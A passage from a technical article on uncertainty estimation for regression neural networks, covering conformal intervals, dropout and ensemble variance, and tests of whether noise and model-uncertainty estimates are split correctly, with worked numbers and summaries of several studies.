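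The 95% coverage is an average over calibration sets as well as over new cases. With a single calibration set of 99 cases, the coverage on new cases typically differs from 95% by about two percentage points. With 999 calibration cases, the difference is about 0.7 points.

The coverage guarantee is also an average over inputs. In the earlier example where half the cases had noise of 1 and half had noise of 5, an interval of constant width covered 95% overall but only 90% of the noisy half. *CLEAR* (Azizi, Bodik and colleagues, 2025) cites a proof that guaranteeing coverage at every input, with finite data and no assumptions about the distribution, requires infinitely wide intervals. If the inputs are continuous, the calibration set almost never contains another case with exactly the same input, so the data can't rule out much larger noise at that point.

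### Letting the width vary

Conformalised quantile regression gives noisy cases wider intervals while keeping the average guarantee. A quantile network first predicts a lower and an upper end for each calibration case. The score of the case is then

score = max(lower end − y, y − upper end)

The score is positive if the label lies outside the interval and negative if it lies inside. If the network predicts 10 to 14, a label of 15 has a score of 1 and a label of 11 has a score of −1. The program sorts the scores, takes the one with the required rank and moves both ends of every interval outwards by that amount. If that score is 0.5, the interval 10 to 14 becomes 9.5 to 14.5, and if it is −0.5, the interval narrows to 10.5 to 13.5. Every interval changes by the same amount, so the differences in width come from the quantile network.

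Another way is to divide each calibration error by an estimate of its expected size, take a quantile of the results, and multiply that quantile by the estimate for each new case. *Conditional validity of heteroskedastic conformal regression* (2023) calls the estimate a difficulty function and notes that it is often the predicted standard deviation of the noise.

Romano and colleagues compared these approaches on 11 datasets with a target of 90%. They divided the labels by their average size, so the widths have no units:

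| Neural network | Average width | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error, constant width | 2.16 | 89.9% |
| Squared error, width scaled by predicted error | 1.81 | 90.0% |
| Quantiles, no calibration | 1.49 | 88.5% |
| Quantiles, conformal | 1.40 | 90.1% |

Conformal quantile intervals were about a third narrower than intervals of constant width. They were also narrower than the uncalibrated quantile intervals, partly because Romano and colleagues also tuned the quantile levels of the conformal version. Scaling by predicted error worked less well, probably because the second network was trained on the first network's errors on training data, which are poor predictors of its errors on new cases if it overfits.

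### When dropout variance sets the widths

If the dropout standard deviation is the difficulty function, conformal calibration will fix the overall coverage but, like the scaling factor of Laves and colleagues, will leave the relative widths of the intervals unchanged.

The table returns to the earlier example, with a dropout standard deviation of 0.1 for half the cases and 0.5 for the other half, and varies the noise. It assumes bell-shaped noise, no error in the predicted mean and a large calibration set:

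| Noise where dropout gives 0.1 | Noise where dropout gives 0.5 | Conformal intervals | Intervals that cover 95% of each half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | ±2.0 and ±9.8 | ±2.0 and ±9.8 |
| 5 | 5 | ±8.2 and ±41 | ±9.8 and ±9.8 |
| 5 | 1 | ±8.2 and ±41 | ±9.8 and ±2.0 |

Average coverage is 95% in every row, but the widths are right only if the dropout standard deviation is proportional to the noise. In the last row, intervals for the clean cases are about 20 times too wide, and those for the noisy cases miss 10% of labels. A constant width would be better, and adding the correct noise variance before calibration would again give almost the right widths in every row.

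Azizi and colleagues found the same effect when they measured model uncertainty by the disagreement between models fitted to 100 resamples of the data. On simulated data with constant noise, intervals that used only this disagreement covered slightly too few labels where data were dense and were too wide where data were sparse. Intervals that used only a noise estimate covered too few labels where data were sparse.

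They then predicted house prices in Ames, Iowa, from only two features, which leaves a lot of noise. The disagreement-only intervals averaged about $108,000 wide and covered 87% of prices, against a target of 90%. Their own method multiplies the noise estimate and the disagreement by separate factors and adds the results. Its intervals were about $95,000 wide and covered 89%.

Across 17 datasets, intervals based only on disagreement were 17.5% wider than those that combined disagreement with a noise estimate. Intervals based only on a good noise estimate were just 3% wider than the combined ones, so on typical test cases the noise estimate mattered much more than the disagreement.

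*Enhanced Data-Driven Product Development via Gradient Based Optimization* (2026) describes a variation that takes quantiles of the Monte Carlo dropout distribution and uses held-out data to find the quantile level that gives the right coverage. If that distribution consists only of dropout passes, such a level may not exist, because no quantile can lie beyond the most extreme pass. With 100 passes and a dropout standard deviation of 0.14, the full range is about ±0.35. If the noise has a standard deviation of 2, this range covers only about 14% of labels.

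#### The right width does not reveal the noise

A conformal interval covers the total error but does not show how much of it is noise. Suppose a network's errors are bell-shaped with a standard deviation of 5. They could be all noise, or they could combine noise with a standard deviation of 3 and model error with a standard deviation of 4, since 3² + 4² = 5². The 95% conformal interval is ±9.8 in both cases. More training data could narrow it to as little as ±5.9 in the second case but would not help in the first.

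*CREDO* (2026) addresses this by building the interval from a set of plausible distributions and then calibrating it. The interval widens where data are scarce, and the method reports separate parts for noise and model uncertainty. The coverage guarantee applies only to the whole interval, so both parts could be wrong even if the coverage is right.

### Costs and choices

The choice depends mainly on whether the user needs a range, the full shape of the noise or a separate estimate of model uncertainty.

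| Method | Main cost | When to choose it |
|---|---|---|
| Quantile regression | One output per quantile; new levels need retraining | A range is enough and the noise is lopsided or varies with the input |
| Mixture density network | Unstable training; the user must choose the number of peaks | Labels have a few distinct peaks and their positions matter |
| Network with a random input | Difficult approximate training and many samples per prediction | The noise is complicated and the user also needs model uncertainty |
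| Flow | A second model to train | Each case has several related outputs with complicated noise |
| Conformal calibration | Held-out data | Average coverage matters and new cases resemble the old ones |

In the depth test, HybridFlow took 36 hours to train, compared with 25 for the networks with a Gaussian noise output. Conformal calibration takes almost no computation, but the cases held out for it can't be used for training. Dewolf and colleagues found that using 75% of the data for training instead of 50% narrowed the intervals by 7% on average, with no significant change in coverage.

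Conformal calibration can also be added to any other method in the table. A user with a trained dropout network and a few hundred labelled examples not used in training could start with a constant-width conformal interval, then train a quantile network if the errors are clearly larger for some inputs than for others.

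## Testing whether the two parts of the uncertainty mean what they say

The noise term and the model term can add up to the right total even if both are wrong. Held-out labels are enough to check the total, but to check the split, the tester has to vary the noise or the training data, retrain the network and see which term changes.

| Test | Expected result | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Count the held-out labels inside the 95% intervals, overall and by subgroup | About 95% in every subgroup | Much lower coverage in some subgroups, even if the overall figure is 95% |
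| Group held-out cases by predicted variance | The mean squared error in each group matches its average predicted variance | Errors are larger than predicted, or equally large in every group |
| Add noise of known variance s² to the labels | The noise term rises by s² | It rises by much less, or the model term rises instead |
| Enlarge the training set | The model term falls and the noise term stays the same | The noise term falls too, or the model term does not fall |
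| Remove a region of inputs from the training set | The model term rises in that region | It stays flat while the errors there grow |

### Checking the total

A dropout variance with no noise term fails the first two tests whenever the data are noisy. Adding a noise term often corrects the overall coverage, and coverage within subgroups then becomes the harder test. Coverage varies more by chance in small subgroups. With 100 independent cases, the coverage of correct 95% intervals has a standard error of 2.2 percentage points, so 92% in one subgroup could easily be chance, but 85% is a clear failure.

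The subgroups should depend only on things the user knows before seeing the label. If the labels are pure noise and the 95% interval is exactly right, the interval misses half of the highest 5% of labels. Bench and colleagues tested networks that detect an irregular heartbeat and found the uncertainty less reliable within groups based on the true diagnosis than overall, but even a perfect model would show some of that difference.

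Their blood-pressure results show why the test cases should resemble the cases the network will be used on. On patients absent from the training data, one network's intervals for systolic pressure were meant to contain 68% of the readings but contained 65%. After conformal calibration on a separate group of patients, they contained 59%. The calibration set had 16,200 recordings but came from 45 people, who may have differed from the 144 people in the test set.

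The second test compares the size of the actual errors with the size predicted. If a group of cases has an average predicted variance of 4 and a mean squared error of 9, the typical error is 1.5 times as large as predicted. Bench and colleagues found an average gap of about 6% for systolic pressure with one dropout network that also predicted the noise. Individual errors scatter widely even when the predicted standard deviation is exactly right, so it can only be checked on groups of cases. Bench and colleagues took the wide scatter in their results as a sign that the uncertainty was unreliable for single patients, but scatter alone doesn't show this.

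### Changing the labels and the training data

Suppose the noise term is 9 and the tester adds random numbers with a standard deviation of 4 to the training labels. The noise term should rise by 16 to 25, which raises the noise standard deviation from 3 to 5. The model term should rise only a little, because noisier labels leave the function slightly less certain. If the noise term rises by much less than 16, the network may have fitted the added noise. Adding noise to the labels of only half the inputs also tests whether the network assigns the added noise to the right inputs.

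To test the effect of more data, researchers usually train on a quarter of the dataset, then half, then all of it, and compare the two terms on the same test cases. Kendall and Gal's depth network gave roughly the expected result, although a dropout network's model term need not fall as data are added. If the noise term shrinks, it probably included model error at first. If it grows, it was probably too small at first, because the network had fitted the noise in a small training set. The extra data must come from the same population, since a new source with worse measurements would raise the true noise.

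For the last test, the tester removes every training case in one region, such as all houses above a certain size, and retrains the network. The true noise there is unchanged, but the network no longer has labels from which to estimate it, so its noise term in that region is a guess. The tester can use the removed labels to check whether the total uncertainty is large enough. Removing one region from the middle of the data and another from the edge is useful because dropout intervals can widen beyond the data but stay flat in a gap.

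### A correct total with the wrong split

The numbers in this table are invented. They describe a network whose noise term includes most of its model error:

| Situation (invented) | True noise variance | True squared error of the mean | Actual total | Stated noise term | Stated model term | Stated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original training set | 9 | 16 | 25 | 24 | 1 | 25 |
| Noise of variance 4 added to the labels | 13 | 16 | 29 | 28 | 1 | 29 |
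| Four times as much training data | 9 | 4 | 13 | 12.5 | 0.5 | 13 |

The stated total is right in every row, so the network passes both tests of the total. It also passes the added-noise test, because its noise term rises by exactly 4. That test checks only the change in the noise term, so it can't detect an error that was there from the start.

The larger training set reveals the problem, because the noise term falls from 24 to 12.5 when it should be 9 for both training sets. Four times as much data lowers the squared error by 12 and narrows the 95% interval from ±9.8 to ±7.1. A user who trusted the original split between noise and model uncertainty would have concluded that more data could lower the squared error by at most 1.

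Even this test would miss model error that more data could not remove. The squared error of the mean would stay at 16 and the noise term at 24, as if the noise really were that large. The user would then need an independent estimate of the noise, such as one from cases with identical inputs, or a better model whose squared error fell below 24.

### How a biased model's error ends up in the noise term

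Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Why machine learning models fail to fully capture epistemic uncertainty*, produced this kind of error in a simulation. They generated labels from a known function:

y = sin( 1 / (5(x + 0.16)³) ) + ε

The inputs x lie between 0 and 1, and the noise has variance x⁴. Between 0 and 0.2, the function goes through about seven full waves, but only about 7% of the inputs fall there, and the noise has a standard deviation of at most 0.04. Near 1, the function is smooth, data are plentiful and the noise is large. A correct method should therefore report mostly model uncertainty below 0.2 and mostly noise near 1.

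#### Simulating each source of model uncertainty

Jiménez and colleagues distinguish four sources of model uncertainty. The network may be unable to represent the true function. The training set is only one of many possible random samples. The training procedure is random because it starts from random weights. Finally, the new cases may come from a different population.

To measure the effects of the sample and the procedure, they drew 20 training sets and trained 10 networks on each, from different starting weights. They did this for training sets of 50, 100 and 500 examples. At any input, the squared error of the predicted mean, averaged over all 200 networks, is then

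squared bias + variance between training sets + average variance between starting weights

Suppose the true mean is 10. Two networks trained on one dataset from different starting weights predict 9 and 11, and two trained the same way on another dataset predict 13 and 15. The variance between starting weights is 1 within each dataset. The dataset averages are 10 and 14, so the variance between datasets is 4. The overall average is 12, so the squared bias is 4. The three parts add up to 9, which is the average squared error of the four predictions.

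A deep ensemble trained on the first dataset alone would give a model term of 1. Jiménez and colleagues point out that such an ensemble measures only the randomness of the training procedure, because all its members are trained on the same data. Monte Carlo dropout uses one dataset and one training run, so its passes do not directly sample the variation between datasets or between training runs.

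#### More data made the networks more confident in a wrong curve

In the region with the waves, deep ensembles overestimated the noise at every sample size. Their predicted mean missed the waves, so the labels lay roughly evenly above and below it, as noisy labels would. A flat line through waves of this height would have a mean squared error of about 0.5, while the true noise variance there is at most 0.0016. As the dataset grew, the model term shrank, but the noise term in this region stayed too high. Jiménez and colleagues therefore reject the common claim that the noise estimate can be trusted when the model term is low.

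They report similar behaviour for seven other methods, including Monte Carlo dropout with a dropout rate of 20%. The table gives averages over the test set for four of the approaches:

| Approach | Model term, 100 examples | Model term, 500 examples | Absolute bias, 100 examples | Absolute bias, 500 examples | Error of noise estimate, 100 examples | Error of noise estimate, 500 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
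| Networks trained on resampled data | 0.041 | 0.013 | 0.084 | 0.044 | 0.248 | 0.076 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.007 | 0.004 | 0.147 | 0.100 | 0.235 | 0.122 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.009 | 0.008 | 0.190 | 0.119 | 0.334 | 0.163 |
| Gaussian process | 0.008 | 0.008 | 0.194 | 0.172 | 0.308 | 0.152 |

The variance between the resampled networks fell by about two thirds with the larger training set, but dropout's model term hardly changed. Jiménez and colleagues compare the bias directly with the model term, which exaggerates the difference because the bias is in the units of the label and the model term is a variance. The square of dropout's average bias at 500 examples is 0.014, still well above its model term of 0.008, and the average squared bias must be at least 0.014.

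The scale of the noise estimates is less clear. The resampled networks' estimates average 1.04, with an average error of 0.076, although x⁴ averages only about 0.44 over these inputs. The rows can still be compared with each other. The function is unusually hard to learn, so the experiment proves that the failure can happen, but not how often.

Jiménez and colleagues found dropout's noise term too high on the left, but its average would not have revealed the problem, rising from 0.90 to 1.06 as the dataset grew. The dataset-size test therefore needs to cover regions of the input as well as the overall average.

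### Wind power: both terms fall as data grow

*A Posterior-Predictive Variance Decomposition for Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty* (Chen, Yu and Muttaqi, 2026) applied similar tests to wind-power forecasts, where nobody can repeat a past measurement to estimate the noise. It compared deep ensembles, a Bayesian network and DropConnect, a variant of dropout that switches off individual weights instead of whole units. All the networks also predicted a noise variance.

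The first test used an artificial curve whose noise grew with the input. The training inputs ran from 0 to 10 and the test inputs from 10 to 15. Beyond 10, the model term rose for all three methods, as it should, but the noise terms were unreliable. For the ensembles and the Bayesian network, they levelled off although the true noise kept growing.

Data from a real turbine gave a similar result for the model term. Most of the 50,500 samples had wind speeds between 2 and 11 metres per second, and the model term was lower in that range than at higher speeds. However, Chen and colleagues stopped training early because fully trained networks tended to have a low model term everywhere. So the model term can respond to sparse data, but in a fully trained forecasting network it might be too low at high wind speeds to warn users that data are sparse there.

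The dataset-size test used three years of hourly wind-power data from Great Britain. The most recent 10% served as the test set, and the training sets ranged from a tenth of the remaining data to all of it. The model term fell steadily with more training data, but the noise term also fell, levelling off once the ensembles had about 30% of the training data and the Bayesian network about 50%.

Chen and colleagues attribute the falling noise term to underfitting. With little data, the networks had not learned the relationship properly, so their noise estimates included part of their own error. This explanation is probably right, but it also means the split between noise and model uncertainty failed on the small datasets. Someone with only a tenth of the data would have overestimated the noise, as in the invented example.

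They acknowledge that a limited model adds a bias term, which they do not estimate, and say that the sum of the other two terms is therefore too small by that amount. This is true only if the noise term equals the true noise. A noise term trained on the network's errors can include the bias, as it did in the simulation by Jiménez and colleagues. The total can then be right even though the split between the two terms is wrong.

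### Comparing the estimates with a known truth

Real datasets don't come with the correct values of the data noise or the model uncertainty. Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026), in *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, therefore built datasets for which they could calculate both. They kept the inputs of 13 real datasets and replaced the labels. For each task, they generated the new labels by drawing a function from a known prior and adding noise of known variance. They then updated the prior on the training labels to get the correct distribution over functions given those labels.

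They define the total uncertainty as the posterior risk, the expected loss of the network's actual prediction averaged over all these plausible functions. With squared error it has three parts:

posterior risk = noise variance + variance of the plausible functions + (prediction − average of the plausible functions)²

The last two parts make up the model uncertainty. Suppose the noise variance is 4 and two equally plausible functions predict 9 and 11, but the network predicts 13. The posterior risk is 4 + 1 + 9 = 14, of which 10 is model uncertainty. If every dropout pass returned 13, the dropout variance would be zero.

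This definition avoids two problems. The variance of the plausible functions alone, which is 1 here, leaves out the network's own error. Comparing the network with the one true function leaves out that variance, so a lucky guess in a region without data would count as having no model uncertainty.

#### Most methods miss part of the network's own error

Wizgall and colleagues used three kinds of prior, four noise patterns and two ways of choosing the training inputs, one of which left out the outermost fifth of the data. This gave 312 tasks, each repeated ten times. They scored 17 methods by rank correlation with the truth, which is 1 if a method puts all the test cases in the right order and about 0 if its order is random.

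The correlations ranged from 0.42 to 0.86 for the noise term and from 0.16 to 0.69 for the model term. VLGP (a Gaussian-process method) and SNGP-Het (a neural network with a Gaussian process as its output layer) did best on both. Evidential learning, which trains a single network to output its own model uncertainty, was among the worst. The rankings were similar across datasets, noise patterns and priors, although methods did somewhat better when the true function came from a prior like their own.

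For every method, the model term matched the variance of the plausible functions better than the full model uncertainty. This supports the argument by Jiménez and colleagues that the usual model term leaves out bias. But rank correlation depends only on order, so a method whose variances were all a hundred times too small could still score 1. A good score therefore does not guarantee intervals of the right width.

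#### How much should the two terms rise and fall together?

The true noise term and the true model term are correlated, because noisy labels carry less information about the function. In Wizgall and colleagues' tasks, the correlation between the true noise and the variance of the plausible functions averaged 0.42. A high correlation between a method's estimates of the two terms therefore doesn't prove that the method has failed to separate them, although some researchers treat it as proof. Chen and colleagues cite an earlier benchmark in which the rank correlation between the estimates was at least 0.78 for nearly all of 19 methods.

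They therefore subtract the true correlation from the estimated one and call the difference excess entanglement. For dropout, the estimated correlation was 0.50. The excess was 0.08 when they defined model uncertainty as the variance of the plausible functions, and 0.24 when they included the network's own error. For deep ensembles, the excess was −0.07 and 0.10, respectively. One tree-based method had a correlation of 1.00, so its two terms ranked the cases identically.

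Low entanglement alone does not show that the two estimates are correct either. Two columns of random numbers would be uncorrelated but useless, and in this benchmark the methods with the least excess entanglement were not the most accurate.

#### Detecting unfamiliar inputs is a different test

Wizgall and colleagues also trained the methods on white wines and checked whether the model term was higher for red wines. Each method's score was the chance that a randomly chosen red wine had a higher model term than a randomly chosen white one, so guessing would score 0.5. Dropout scored 0.94 and the ensemble 0.97. But most red wines lie far from the white ones in their chemical measurements, and ranking the wines by this distance alone scored 0.98.

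When they compared only red and white wines at similar distances from the training data, dropout's score fell to 0.53 and the ensemble's to 0.67. VLGP and SNGP-Het, the best methods in the main benchmark, scored 0.53 and 0.55. A classifier trained to tell the wines apart reached 0.95, so the measurements did contain enough information to distinguish them. A model term that rises for one kind of unfamiliar input may therefore not rise for another, and the test with a removed region is most informative when that region resembles the inputs the user is worried about.

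### Is the split worth keeping?

All these tests depend on noise and model uncertainty each having a correct value. Gillis and Trappenberg, who call the division a modelling convention, would accept such a value only for a given set of inputs and a given class of models. Some splits are still better than others, and the invented network's noise term of 24 is wrong once the inputs are fixed.

Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, go further and recommend replacing the two categories. They argue that researchers use the two words for many different quantities, including the scatter in the training data, the scatter in the test data and the model's own estimate of either. They would start from the decision the user has to make and define uncertainty as the loss the user expects from the best available action, given the model's predictions.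 This is the variance when the prediction is a single number scored by squared error, and the entropy when it is a distribution scored by its log-likelihood.

They define the reducible part by comparing the uncertainty before and after collecting data:

expected reduction = uncertainty now − expected uncertainty after the new data

How far more data can reduce the uncertainty depends on which data the user plans to collect and how the model learns from them. In the earlier example, results differed between laboratories with a standard deviation of 0.5. Further readings in one laboratory cannot reduce the uncertainty about the true value below 0.5, but one reading from each of 25 laboratories would reduce it to about 0.1.

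Bickford Smith and colleagues also tested a common entropy-based version of the model term, the mutual information between a new label and the weights. They used models simple enough to solve exactly. With few data, it was a poor estimate of how much the uncertainty would fall in the long run. It was closer to how much one more observation would reveal about the weights. This may explain why it still works well for choosing which cases to label next, since that is done in small steps.

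The argument for keeping the two categories is that some situations can't be told apart by their total uncertainty alone. Hüllermeier and Waegeman give the example of a weather forecaster who may be quite sure that the chance of rain is 50%, or may give 20% as a best guess based on very little data. Only the second forecast is likely to change much with more information. They concede that the source of the uncertainty may not matter to someone who has to decide immediately.

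Bickford Smith and colleagues are right that "reducible" has no definite meaning without a plan for collecting data. But many users plan simply to collect more cases of the same kind with the same inputs. For that plan, the two categories are a useful shorthand, provided the user has tested the estimates.

### Which part matters for which decision

Whether to collect more data depends on how much it would reduce the error. The model term is weak evidence of that reduction, because the noise term may include bias that more data may not remove. A safer test is to train on half the data, then on all of it, and compare the errors on new cases. The model term is more useful for choosing which cases to label, since that only requires ranking the cases well.

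A network's noise term combines measurement noise with real differences between the objects, as in the earlier gauge example. A better instrument reduces only the measurement noise. Measuring the same objects repeatedly shows how large each part is.

Declining to predict makes sense when the alternative is better, so which part of the uncertainty matters depends on the alternative. Suppose two cases each have a total variance of 25. The true split is 24 for noise and 1 for model uncertainty in the first case, and 4 for noise and 21 for model uncertainty in the second. An expert who sees the same inputs as the model can reduce the expected squared error by at most 1 in the first case and by up to 21 in the second. An expert who can also examine the patient or visit the house has extra inputs, and may do better in the first case too. If declining means giving no answer and incurring a fixed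 penalty, only the total variance matters, and the user should treat both cases alike.

An interval for a new label also requires only the total uncertainty. In the invented example, the network's 95% interval of ±9.8 is correct for the original training set, even though its split between noise and model uncertainty is badly wrong. An interval for the conditional mean requires the model uncertainty alone, including any bias. The wrong split makes this interval much too narrow, because the network's model variance of 1 gives ±2.0, while the error in the mean has a variance of 16, which requires ±7.8.
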